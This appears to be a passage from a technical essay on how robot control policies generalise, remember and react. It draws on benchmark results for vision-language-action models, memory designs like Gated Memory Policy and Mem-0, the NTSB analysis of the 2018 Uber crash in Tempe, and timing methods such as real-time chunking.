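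Developers still use domain randomisation to train controllers for balance and movement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller trained on over 1,000 hours of human motion data and in more than 200,000 randomised simulated environments running in parallel. Figure says the controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. But people still choose what the simulator varies, and varying the stiffness of a door's hinge won't prepare a policy for a locked door.

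A policy that has to work with every hinge may also be a compromise, such as always pulling slowly. It could perform better if it could identify each hinge.

### Adaptation during use

In 2021, Ashish Kumar and colleagues applied this idea to a four-legged robot with a three-step method called rapid motor adaptation.

1. In simulation, the software has the true values of friction, load and motor strength. One network compresses them into a short code z, and the walking policy learns to choose its actions from z and the robot's current state.
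2. A second network learns to estimate z from about the last half-second of the robot's states and commands.
3. On the real robot, where nobody can supply the true values, the policy uses the estimate.

Under a heavy load, the robot's legs move less than usual in response to the same commands. Within a fraction of a second, the estimate of z changes and the policy adjusts the robot's gait. The robot can walk over ground that the simulator never included if some value of z produces a suitable gait there. The networks don't change during use, so the range of possible responses is fixed once training ends.

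Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) enabled a six-legged robot to search for a new gait after damage. Beforehand, software simulated the undamaged robot and stored about 13,000 gaits that used the legs in different proportions, with a predicted speed for each. When a broken leg slowed the robot down, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed and measured the actual speed. It then revised its predictions for that gait and similar ones, so one failure could rule out a whole group that relied on the broken leg. The robot usually found a gait that worked within two minutes, without diagnosing the damage. The method does require a measure of success, a store of alternatives and a task that allows several failed attempts, which carrying a full cup may not.

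Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, introduced in 2025, also learns from its own attempts and from corrections by people who take control when it goes wrong. The company reported that this more than doubled the rate at which the model completed some of its hardest tasks. But this learning happens in further training after the attempts, so it can't rescue an attempt that goes wrong.

极客公园 reports that Helix 2.5 stepped back and changed its stance when it was badly placed to reach something. This flexibility is useful, but Figure didn't change the policies between homes or use the test results to improve them. A robot that failed to grip a slippery duvet therefore began its next attempt no better prepared, unless it had some other form of memory. The same article reports that some people in robotics now expect more because of GPT-6, a general AI model that can try an unfamiliar task, use the feedback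 and correct itself. They are impressed by this way of learning rather than by the model's speed or stability in controlling robots.

### The right object but a failed grasp

Success rates alone don't show which part of a task a policy failed to carry over. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore measured three stages separately in *From Intention to Execution*. They gave a simulated robot arm instructions such as "put the carrot on the plate" and recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, which they call "intention", whether it grasped the object, and whether the arm completed the task. Their 50 tasks introduced unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions and distracting items, and each policy attempted every task 72 times.

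These are the results for π0, Physical Intelligence's earlier VLA, after fine-tuning on the dataset that matched the simulated robot:

| Tasks | Close to correct object | Grasped it | Completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 99% | 78% | 48% |
| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 94% | 64% | 49% |
| Unfamiliar place to put it | 100% | 66% | 24% |
| Indirect description plus distracting objects | 39% | 17% | 11% |
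| All categories | 85% | 54% | 30% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that the networks' ability to interpret pictures and language carries over to new situations better than their control of the arm. The large gap between the first and last columns supports this, but novelty doesn't explain all of it, since the policy already failed about half of the original tasks. Its success rate did not fall when the objects to pick up were unfamiliar. Policies generally grasped an unfamiliar drink can more reliably than a familiar carrot, so an object's shape apparently mattered more than whether it was in the training data.

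The word "intention" is also too strong, since a gripper can pass near an object by chance. Octo Small, a weaker policy, came close to the correct object in 32 per cent of runs but completed the task in fewer than 2 per cent.

Other results are harder to explain by weak motor control. Changing only the object's destination could alter the grasp rate by up to 40 percentage points, although the grasp should have been the same. Policies performed fairly well when the instruction used the phrase "rabbit's favorite vegetable" or when there were extra objects on the table, but they went for the wrong object much more often when the instruction used that phrase and a toy rabbit was present. All of them made similar errors when the instruction mentioned orange juice and there was an orange on the table.

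A second version of π0 started from a network trained on pictures and text, then learned only from the matching robot dataset. It completed 49 per cent of all runs, against 30 per cent for the version that had also trained on many other robots. More varied robot data did not help here, possibly because the smaller dataset matched the test robot so closely.

### Familiar objects in new positions

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested directly for a shortcut. A simulated arm had to grasp the object named in the instruction from among an apple, an orange, a mug, a marker pen and a Rubik's Cube. At the easiest level, each object stayed within its own 4 by 6 centimetre area. Popular benchmarks use similar layouts, though LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of one of them, also tests changes in placement. At the hardest level, any object could be anywhere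 on a 35 by 50 centimetre surface. They trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, afresh at each level and tested it 100 times.

| Area for each object | Grasped the right object | Grasped any object | Ended within 5 cm of the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Whole surface | 2% | 12% | 4% |

At the easiest level, a gripper that went to the centre of the correct area would always end within 5 centimetres of the object, even without a camera. At the third level, it would do so only about 41 per cent of the time, because a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres covers that share of the area. The policy succeeded 100 per cent of the time, so it used its cameras, probably to find whatever was in the area it associated with the instruction.

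In another experiment, the researchers trained the policy with each object in three of five areas, then tested it with that object in the other two. The policy had trained with every object and every area, but never in these combinations. Its success rate fell from 44 per cent to zero. It still grasped something in 31 per cent of runs, but ended near the right object in only 2 per cent. The new positions were no harder to reach, so this is strong evidence that the policy relied on a shortcut.

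Emukpere and colleagues attribute the failures across the whole surface mainly to choosing the wrong object, but their other results don't fully support this. With only one object on the surface, and so no wrong one to choose, SmolVLA still succeeded in just 15 per cent of runs. Adding a second object cut the rate of grasping anything from 24 to 4 per cent. If the policy had only been choosing the wrong object, that rate should have stayed about the same. The policy evidently also had trouble finding and grasping an object in an arbitrary position.

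Increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 brought no improvement for SmolVLA and raised the success rate of π0.5 only from 4 to 6 per cent. This is weaker evidence against scaling than it appears, because with the default settings the policy did not complete one pass through the larger dataset. Training used 30,000 batches of 128 moments, or 3.84 million in all, while 100,000 demonstrations of 2.5 seconds, sampled 20 times a second, contain 5 million. The demonstrations also all showed the same five objects, and during fine-tuning the researchers left the part of π0.5 that processes images unchanged.

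### Would more data close the gap?

Figure's *Introducing Index* takes the optimistic view that "Generalization is a Data Problem". The best argument for this view is that broader data has repeatedly improved performance in new places without anyone writing rules for them. Homes vary enormously, but mostly in ways that recur, because people buy similar furniture and use it in similar ways. Data can also include mistakes and second attempts, from which a policy might learn to try another grasp whenever the first one fails, whatever the reason. This response would cover events that nobody recorded.

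There might also be enough data to include many rare events. Figure reports that its app processes 30 minutes of uploaded video every second, or about 2.6 million minutes a day. Suppose the videos show one cupboard opening every ten minutes, a handle comes off once in 100,000 openings, and a policy needs 50 examples. The app would collect those examples in about 19 days.

The same calculation also supports the sceptics. Collecting 50 examples of an event a thousand times rarer would take about 53 years, and a home may present many different events this rare. Their best argument is that more recordings widen the range of situations a policy is prepared for, but leave its actions outside that range as unreliable as before. The failures with new combinations of familiar objects and areas suggest that situations can fall outside that range even when they closely resemble the recorded ones.

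Nikolai Ensslen, a robotics entrepreneur, goes further, according to 极客公园. He considers Helix 2.5's results proof that imitation learning does not generalise, because a system that generalises should work in a new place every time. This confuses generalisation with reliability. A robot that completes 56 per cent of its tasks in both new homes and its training homes has generalised with no loss of performance, even though it is unreliable.

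Tony Zhao, who runs Figure's competitor Sunday Robotics, makes the more modest objection that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. His company reports 778 successes in 785 attempts at folding a garment. At that rate, a robot would fold four in a row about 96 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for Figure's four towels, but the robots, items and test conditions were different. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, published by Market Business News, reports that Figure itself accepts that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved. In its 2026 review, the research institute Epoch AI advises against assuming that a robot's skill transfers to other settings unless someone has shown that it does, because most demonstrations use robots fine-tuned for particular tasks and places.

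If Helix's success rate rose from 56 to 90 per cent as Index grew, Figure would have a much better product, but the dispute would remain open. Both sides can expect more data to help with ordinary toys, towels and beds. More specific tests would separate their predictions:

- Developers could run the same tasks in the training homes and in new ones. If more data narrows the difference between the two success rates, it is improving transfer as well as general skill.
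- They could remove every example of one kind of event, such as a jammed door, and then train on increasing amounts of everything else. If success with jammed doors rises anyway, the policy has learned something that reaches beyond its examples. If it stays flat until jammed doors return to the data, the sceptics are right about that event.
- They could compare first and second attempts after an unfamiliar failure. A policy that has learned a general way of dealing with trouble should change its approach and succeed more often than one that starts again from the same position.

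The withheld event has to be absent from the pretraining data as well as the task data. That would be difficult to check because the collection contains millions of household videos.

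## What a robot must remember

More training data can prepare a policy for more kinds of kitchen, but it doesn't include what happened in this kitchen five minutes ago. Suppose the owner asks the kitchen robot to add one spoonful of salt to a pot of soup. The robot adds the salt, which dissolves, and puts the spoon back where it was. The camera image now looks the same as before, but the right action has changed from adding salt to leaving the pot alone.

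### One image, two right actions

This is another case of partial observability, like the locked door that looks just like an unlocked one. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally. Two histories, h and h′, can end in the same observation even though the expert, π*, would act differently after each, so that π*(h) ≠ π*(h′). A controller without memory computes its action from the current observation alone, so it acts the same way in both cases and must be wrong in at least one.

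Such a controller either never adds salt to the soup or never stops adding it. Choosing at random helps only a little. If the robot adds a spoonful with probability q each time it looks at the pot, and otherwise serves the soup, the chance of exactly one spoonful is q(1 − q), which is never more than 25 per cent. A sharper camera or more demonstrations cannot raise that limit.

The same problem can stop a robot completely. In *Gated Memory Policy*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to lift a cube, hold it for two seconds and put it back. A policy without memory had no record of how long it had been waiting, so it held the cube in the air until time ran out.

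A robot can sometimes do without memory if it leaves a visible trace of what it has done. For example, it could put the salt jar to the left of the stove after salting the soup, and the next image would show that this step was done. But this requires somebody to know in advance which fact will matter.

### Updating a belief

Engineers can also have the robot keep a belief, which is a probability for each state the world might be in. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' theorem gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b:

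b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

Here T is the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, O is the probability of observing o in state s′, and N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The soup has two states, salted and unsalted.

1. The owner sometimes salts the soup without saying so, and the robot starts with a belief of 0.2 that it is salted.
2. The robot tips its spoon over the pot, which works 90 per cent of the time. The belief rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92.
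3. A probe in the soup reads "not salty". It gives this reading for 10 per cent of salted soups and 80 per cent of unsalted ones. The two products are 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.092 and 0.08 × 0.8 = 0.064, so the belief falls to 0.092 / 0.156 ≈ 0.59.

With its belief at 59 per cent, the robot would do better to use the probe again than to add more salt. If it had only a camera, its belief would stay at 92 per cent, because the image would be equally probable in both states.

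If the probabilities are right, this one number contains everything in the history that matters for the salt. But the update only divides probability among the listed states, so if the jar contains sugar, the belief will still move between "salted" and "unsalted". A real kitchen also has far too many possible states to list. Learned policies therefore usually store past images, or a compressed summary of them, and training determines how the policy uses them.

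### The Uber crash in Tempe

Driving software needs memory because a single laser scan shows where a person is but not where that person is going. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator at the wheel to take over if necessary.

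According to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away, but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes software that classified each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and then assigned it a goal based on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its previously detected positions. But whenever the object's classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions.

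| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
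| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's path |

Each time the software changed the woman's label, it treated her as a new object that had never moved. When a label lasted long enough for the software to collect a few positions, it used the goal it had assigned her to predict that she would travel along the adjacent lane, as a car would. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, it never predicted that she would be in front of the Volvo.

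The software could have estimated where she was going without identifying what she was. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved more than three metres sideways between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before the impact. A vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian that has just moved three metres towards the car's lane may well continue into it. With a belief covering both class and movement, the software could have revised its estimate of the class and kept the evidence about movement.

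The design also gave pedestrians a goal only near a crosswalk, and she was not near one. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still predict a pedestrian's path from observed speed if the label "pedestrian" stayed the same. It might have predicted her path despite the missing rule if her label had been stable or her tracking history had survived relabelling. Jaywalking is common, so the situation was unanticipated only in the sense that nobody had supplied a suitable response.

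Smart Cities Dive reports that the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but delayed its planned braking for one second, leaving 0.2 seconds. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. Uber had added it because false alarms might otherwise have caused violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

The software also could brake at no more than 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow down gradually rather than brake at full strength.

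The car hit the woman at 39 mph. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at about 35 mph if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before the impact but kept to both limits, and at about 17 mph if it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment. The one-second delay therefore made little difference by itself, because the braking force would have built up so slowly anyway.

An earlier prediction would have helped far more. Even within its own limits, the car could stop from 45 mph in about 42 metres, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. A correct prediction at any time in the first 3.5 seconds after detection would therefore have been early enough. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software, which takes tracking history into account when predicting paths, would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was the company's own claim about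 a crash it had already studied.

The discarded tracking history was one of several failures, any of which might have been harmless without the others. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator, it found, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it.

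### Within a task, across attempts and for good

The Uber software needed to remember a few seconds of one drive. A household robot may need to remember for longer:

- Memory within a task records what has already happened, such as whether the salt is in the soup.
- Memory across attempts records what the robot has tried and how it turned out. Without it, a robot that has failed to open a locked door may pull in the same way again.
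- Lasting learning changes how the robot acts from then on, so that next week it fetches the key first.

Many current policies have no such memory. *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard version of π0.5, Physical Intelligence's household vision-language-action model, uses only the current observation. Several research groups have built policies with memory, including Mem-0, from *RMBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), and MemoAct (Tan, Li and Jing, 2026).

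| Policy | What it keeps during a run | Uses earlier attempts | Learns lastingly during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Nothing | No | No |
| Chronos | A running summary of the whole run | Within the same run | No |
| MemoAct | Up to six recent and eight older summaries | Within the same run | No |
| Mem-0 | The first image, recent images and a list of finished steps | Within the same run | No |
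| Gated Memory Policy | Past actions and images, usually from the last 120 steps | Yes, within a limited window | No |

Tan and colleagues leave lifelong learning to future work. Even π*0.6 learns only in further training after its attempts.

Even within a task, a policy has to compromise over what to remember. A fixed window of recent images loses the beginning of a long task. Merging similar memories saves space but can lose the order of events. Tan and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot that had to tap a red square with a hammer, then a blue one, then the red one again. The view at the red square was the same before and after the blue tap. A version of their policy, MemoAct, that merged similar memories got the order wrong in 53 per cent of runs. MemoAct itself keeps its most recent memories unmerged and never got the order wrong. It failed in 15 per cent of runs, all because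 of poor control of the hammer.

### Why more history can make a policy worse

Giving a learned policy every past image and action often reduces its success rate. In 2019, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine described one reason, a kind of shortcut learning that they called causal confusion. The policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for the cause of that action. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when someone is in the road. When the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so it never brakes.

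A record of the robot's own past actions can have the same effect as the dashboard light. Suppose a demonstration has 200 steps and the expert changes action only four times. With that record, the robot can learn to repeat its last action, which matches the expert in 98 per cent of steps. But a robot that follows this rule and starts by standing still will never move.

Gao and colleagues offer two other explanations. A longer history gives the policy many more inputs to fit with the same number of demonstrations, so it can memorise accidental details. A few unfamiliar frames can also make the whole sequence unlike anything in the training data. On three standard simulated tasks that need no memory, a policy given 120 steps of history did much worse than versions given 16 steps or none. On a real arm, a policy given a long history that included past arm positions jittered so severely that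 it never succeeded. These experiments don't distinguish the two explanations from causal confusion, and all three may contribute.

Their remedy, the Gated Memory Policy, has a gate that shuts off the history when the policy doesn't need it. Training has four steps.

1. Train one policy with history and one without, using part of the demonstrations.
2. Compare their predictions on the remaining demonstrations. A moment counts as needing memory if the error without history is more than ten times the error with it.
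3. Train the gate, a small network, to recognise such moments from the current image and arm position.
4. Fix the gate and train the final policy on all the demonstrations.

The comparison uses separate demonstrations because extra history nearly always reduces the error on the training data. The gate tended to stay open when the researchers trained it together with the policy. They also add noise to the recorded past actions, which makes the policy depend less on them and probably makes copying less useful.

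In one simulated task, the bins changed colour, and the robot had to return a cube to a bin that matched the original colour of the bin it came from. The gate was shut 73 per cent of the time. In a version with waits of up to ten minutes, the policy stored 6,000 images and succeeded in 99 per cent of runs.

Other tasks required memory across attempts. A real robot arm had three tries at sliding an object so that it stopped between two lines, and it had to succeed on the last two. The right speed was 1.4 metres per second on a slippery surface and 2.2 on a rough one. A policy without memory always used 1.8 and succeeded in 5 per cent of runs, while a plain long-history policy succeeded in 20 per cent.

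On their own memory tasks, Gao and colleagues report an average improvement of 30.1 per cent over policies with a plain long history. On five tasks from another benchmark, they report a 26.6 per cent improvement over MemoryVLA, an earlier VLA with memory. The gated policy remained competitive with policies without memory on tasks that don't need it.

These results show that a policy can use the outcome of one attempt to improve the next, at least when the demonstrations show it how. In the sliding task, the demonstrator tried the middle speed and then switched to the right one. In a similar simulated task, the demonstrator narrowed the range of speeds after each push. The policy therefore learned to search for one unknown quantity, which is much easier than working out why a door won't open.

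The gate also has no memory of its own, since it receives only the current image and arm position. If the robot finds a door locked, leaves and comes back, the door looks ordinary again. Unless the demonstrations included such returns, the gate may stay shut when the robot needs to recall its failed attempt.

### What the memory benchmarks found

Chen and colleagues define a task's memory requirement as the fewest past observations the best possible policy would have to keep. RMBench has nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Five require one past observation, such as which pad a block came from. The other four require several, such as which battery positions the robot has already tried. Eight policies each learned from 50 demonstrations per task and attempted every task 100 times.

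| Policy | Memory design | One past observation | Several | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP | None | 6.4% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| ACT | None | 6.8% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| QwenOFT | None | 0.0% | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| X-VLA | None | 11.8% | 7.3% | 9.8% |
| π0.5 | None | 14.4% | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| MemER | Selected past images | 9.0% | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| MemoryVLA | Merged past images | 19.6% | 19.3% | 19.4% |
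| Mem-0 | First image, recent images, finished steps | 52.8% | 28.5% | 42.0% |

Unlike the other policies, Mem-0 and MemER were trained on labels marking where each step of a task ends, so their scores don't reflect memory design alone.

For the tasks that require several observations, Mem-0 divides the work into subtasks. A planner uses a list of finished subtasks to choose the next one, and a small classifier detects when the current one is complete. Removing the list lowered the average success rate from 28.5 to 4.8 per cent. Keeping the list but replacing the classifier with perfect signals from the simulator raised the rate from 28.5 to 45.3 per cent. On a task that required pressing buttons a given number of times, every policy scored zero, because a press hardly changes the image. With perfect signals, Mem-0 reached 14 per cent.

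Chen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is detecting when a subtask ends, not storing information. This makes sense for Mem-0, since a memory is of little use if it records a button press that didn't happen. But they did not run a comparable test with perfect memory contents, and the policy still failed more than half the time when given perfect end signals.

The bottleneck may also be specific to designs that divide a task into steps. Chronos has no such classifier and updates one running summary at every moment. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 73.6 per cent on seven of the nine tasks, 22.8 percentage points above Mem-0. The comparison isn't exact, because Chronos used three-dimensional point data and most of the other scores came from earlier publications.

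Dai and colleagues tested more kinds of memory with RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks that involve counting, following hidden objects as containers swap places, identifying an object from an earlier event, and imitating a movement shown in a video. They built 14 versions of π0.5 with different memories and compared them with four earlier methods. The table gives the best version of each main type, with π0.5 and MemER for comparison.

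| Memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| None (π0.5) | 17.9% |
| Compressed running summary | 22.4% |
| Written subgoals from a trained model | 32.7% |
| Selected images plus written subgoals (MemER) | 42.4% |
| Evenly sampled past images | 44.5% |
| Correct written subgoals from the simulator | 84.1% |

No type of memory was best at every task. Written subgoals worked well for picking up a cube a set number of times, but failed almost completely when the robot had to press a button exactly when a moving cube reached its target. With sampled images, the robot succeeded in 42 per cent of those runs. The running summary did badly here, although Chronos used one successfully on RMBench. Dai and colleagues suspect that adding shallow summary layers to an already trained network made training unstable.

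The arm completed most of the tasks when given correct subgoals, so poor motor control doesn't explain most of the failures. But these subgoals included the target's location, which the arm would otherwise have had to remember, and they also changed at the right moment, so the result doesn't show whether memory or timing matters more. In 40 trials on a real arm, π0.5 succeeded 4 times without memory, 19 times with written subgoals and 25 times with sampled images.

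Two RMBench tasks most resemble the locked door example, because the robot has to fail, remember the failure and try something else. In one, the robot tries batteries in different orders and directions until both fit. Mem-0 succeeded in 28 per cent of runs, compared with 26 per cent for X-VLA, which has no explicit memory. Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures more to slipping batteries than to forgetting. In the other task, the robot rearranges coloured blocks until it finds the right order. QwenOFT, which also has no explicit memory, scored highest at 37 per cent, while Mem-0 scored 18 per cent. Mem-0 reached 45 per cent when it was given perfect signals that an attempt had ended, so its memory of failed orders may be useful once it can detect this itself.

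## How reaction time limits recovery

A robot that remembers its failed attempts still needs time to work out what to try next. A locked door doesn't change while the robot plans, but a cup that slides off a 90-centimetre counter reaches the floor in about 0.43 seconds, so even a perfect plan for catching it is useless if it takes 0.6 seconds to produce. The robot can recover only if it notices the event, computes a response and carries it out before the damage happens.

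Better responses usually take longer to compute, because larger networks do more calculations for each output and planners take longer to compare more options. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a vision-language-action model (VLA) with seven billion parameters that took at least 321 milliseconds to produce each output, even after other researchers had optimised it for speed. Many robot arms need a new command every 20 milliseconds. Action chunks give the arm something to do while the network computes, but the robot chose those actions using earlier observations, without information about what is happening now.

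### The timing of an action chunk

Four quantities determine how old that information can get:

- The control interval Δt is the time between commands. At 50 commands a second (50 Hz), it is 20 milliseconds.
- The prediction horizon H is the number of actions in a chunk.
- The execution horizon e is the number of actions the robot carries out from each chunk before it switches to the next. It is also the number of steps from the start of one calculation to the start of the next.
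- The inference delay d is the number of whole control steps between taking an observation and having the chunk computed from it. If this takes δ seconds, d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋.

For the robot to move without pauses, these must satisfy

d ≤ e ≤ H − d

Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No Observation Behind*, explain two limits on when a robot can start calculating its next chunk of actions. The computer handles one calculation at a time, so if each takes d steps, it can't start a new one more often than every d steps. The current chunk must also have at least d actions left when a calculation starts, or the robot will run out before the next chunk arrives.

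Suppose the kitchen robot runs at 50 Hz, its chunks contain 50 actions, and each calculation takes 120 milliseconds, or 6 time steps. Then d = 6 and e can be anything from 6 to 44, and the robot's engineers choose e = 25.

1. At time 0, the robot takes an image and starts computing. It continues with the previous chunk.
2. At 120 milliseconds, the new chunk is ready. The times for its first six actions have passed, so the robot starts with the seventh.
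3. At 500 milliseconds, the robot takes another image and starts the next calculation, still following the current chunk.
4. At 620 milliseconds, the next chunk takes over.

If a cup slips just after the image at time 0, the robot can't start to respond until 620 milliseconds. In that time an object in free fall drops ½ × 9.81 × 0.62² ≈ 1.9 metres. If the cup slips just before the image, the robot can start to respond after 120 milliseconds, when the cup has fallen about 7 centimetres.

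An event can happen at any point in this cycle, so *FASTER* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats reaction time as a random quantity, uniformly distributed between δ and δ + eΔt. Its average is δ + eΔt/2, or 370 milliseconds in this example. If a cup fell from the counter, the robot would issue its first corrective command before the cup hit the floor in about 62 per cent of cases, and the arm would still have to reach the cup.

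| Steps between calculations (e) | Shortest reaction | Average | Longest | Fall during the longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 120 ms | 180 ms | 240 ms | 0.3 m |
| 25 | 120 ms | 370 ms | 620 ms | 1.9 m |
| 44 | 120 ms | 560 ms | 1,000 ms | 4.9 m |

Many robots use a simpler method. They finish the chosen part of a chunk, stop, and compute the next one. With e = 25, this raises the average reaction time only from 370 to 430 milliseconds. Computing during movement removes the pauses, but by itself it shortens reaction time only slightly.

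### Smooth motion against quick response

Engineers don't always choose the smallest possible e, because every new chunk may change the robot's course. In an example from Black and colleagues, an arm has started to pass above an obstacle when a new chunk sends it below. Either path would work, but switching between them causes a jerk, a movement that appeared in no demonstration. Averaging the two chunks reduces the jerk but may steer the arm into the obstacle.

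In *React When You Need To*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on a real arm running π0.5 at 30 Hz. The arm had to pick up a cube, carry it past a person's hand and put it on a plate. The hand stayed still in one version of the task, and in the other the person kept moving it into the arm's path. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

| Steps between calculations | Picked up cube, hand still | Avoided moving hand | Whole task, moving hand |
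|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 10 | 30% | 90% | 15% |
| 30 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Varies with events | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No fixed interval between new action chunks worked well for both parts of the task. The gripper usually pushed the cube away before it had a firm grip if new chunks came frequently, while longer intervals let the arm grasp reliably but then it ran into the hand.

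### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' method, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the movement already under way. It works with networks that, like π0.5, start from random numbers and refine them into actions over several rounds. In the kitchen example, 25 actions of the old chunk are left when a calculation starts. The arm will carry out the next six while the calculation runs, so the software fixes those six in the new chunk. It pulls the following 19 towards the old plan, with a strength that fades to zero, and leaves the last 25 free. The network fills in the rest as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. New observations can still change the later actions, but the arm is less likely to switch paths suddenly.

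The researchers, all from Physical Intelligence, tested the method on real two-armed robots running π0.5. The six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding assorted laundry and putting dishes in a sink. They ran each task ten times for each combination of method and delay, for a total of 480 runs. They added 100 or 200 milliseconds to the normal delay to imitate the slower responses of a larger model or a distant server. Their main measure was throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken.

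Real-time chunking showed no loss of throughput at either added delay, while the stop-and-wait method got steadily worse. At those delays, two methods that averaged overlapping chunks shook the arms violently enough to trigger a safety stop. Real-time chunking was still faster after the researchers subtracted the pauses from the stop-and-wait method's times, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. On most tasks the robot could try again, and the stop-and-wait method often reached a similar final score. Real-time chunking scored much higher on the candle task, where the robot could not retry a failed step.

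The cables and pillows stayed where they were while the network computed, so these tests show that a robot can move well despite a delay. They do not show that it can respond sooner to a surprise. With 200 milliseconds of added delay and a calculation every 25 steps, the robot can take up to about 820 milliseconds to react, however smoothly the arm moves. *DynamicVLA* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested real-time chunking on simulated objects that kept moving. It made the motion slightly smoother than plain switching between chunks but left the success rate at about 40 per cent.

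In Wu and colleagues' tests, real-time chunking never picked up the cube when the hand was still, while the version that started a calculation every 30 steps always did. Real-time chunking avoided the moving hand in 95 per cent of attempts, while the 30-step version always hit it. But real-time chunking started a calculation every 28 steps, almost as rarely, so the interval between calculations can't explain either difference. The way the team combined the chunks or adapted the method to their robot probably mattered too.

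The original method needs extra computation to fill in the chunk. Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved this work into training by teaching the network to continue from fixed actions under simulated delays. This cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds, with similar success and speed at making espresso and building cardboard boxes. However, developers have to decide during training which delays to prepare for.

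### Starting sooner and finishing faster

The last row of the table above comes from event-triggered inference, Wu and colleagues' method. The robot normally uses the longest possible interval, but a small detector compares the current image with the one used to calculate the current chunk, up to 15 times a second. If the difference exceeds a threshold twice in a row, the robot starts a new calculation at once. By these figures, it can usually respond to a visible change within about 0.3 seconds, compared with up to 1.8 seconds at the longest fixed interval. In a task where a person kept moving the plate away, the method succeeded in 85 per cent of attempts, against 60 per cent for the best fixed interval and 5 per cent for stop-and-wait.

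To train the detector, the team ran a policy on recorded demonstrations of the same tasks, most of which included a sudden change. When the demonstrator's actions departed from the chunk of actions the policy had predicted, the detector learned to give that change in the image a high score. It can therefore ignore harmless movement, but nobody has shown that it would react to kinds of events absent from those demonstrations. The appearance of a locked door wouldn't trigger it. Even when the detector works, the robot only gets an earlier response from the same policy, which may not have a suitable one.

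Lu and colleagues' method, FASTER, shortens the calculation itself. Networks like π0.5 typically refine all the actions in a chunk over ten rounds before releasing any of them. The next action is much easier to predict than one a second away, so FASTER finishes it in a single round and sends it to the arm while still refining the later ones. The researchers measured the delays on a fast graphics card (an RTX 4090) and a cheaper one (an RTX 4060), and calculated the average reaction time at 30 Hz with the shortest workable interval.

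| Model and card | Ordinary computing during movement | FASTER |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fast card | 130 ms | 112 ms |
| π0.5, cheaper card | 470 ms | 372 ms |
| X-VLA, fast card | 180 ms | 78 ms |
| X-VLA, cheaper card | 600 ms | 229 ms |

The tenfold speedup that Lu and colleagues report applies only to refining the first action. The network also has to process the images and the instruction, which takes most of the remaining time in π0.5.

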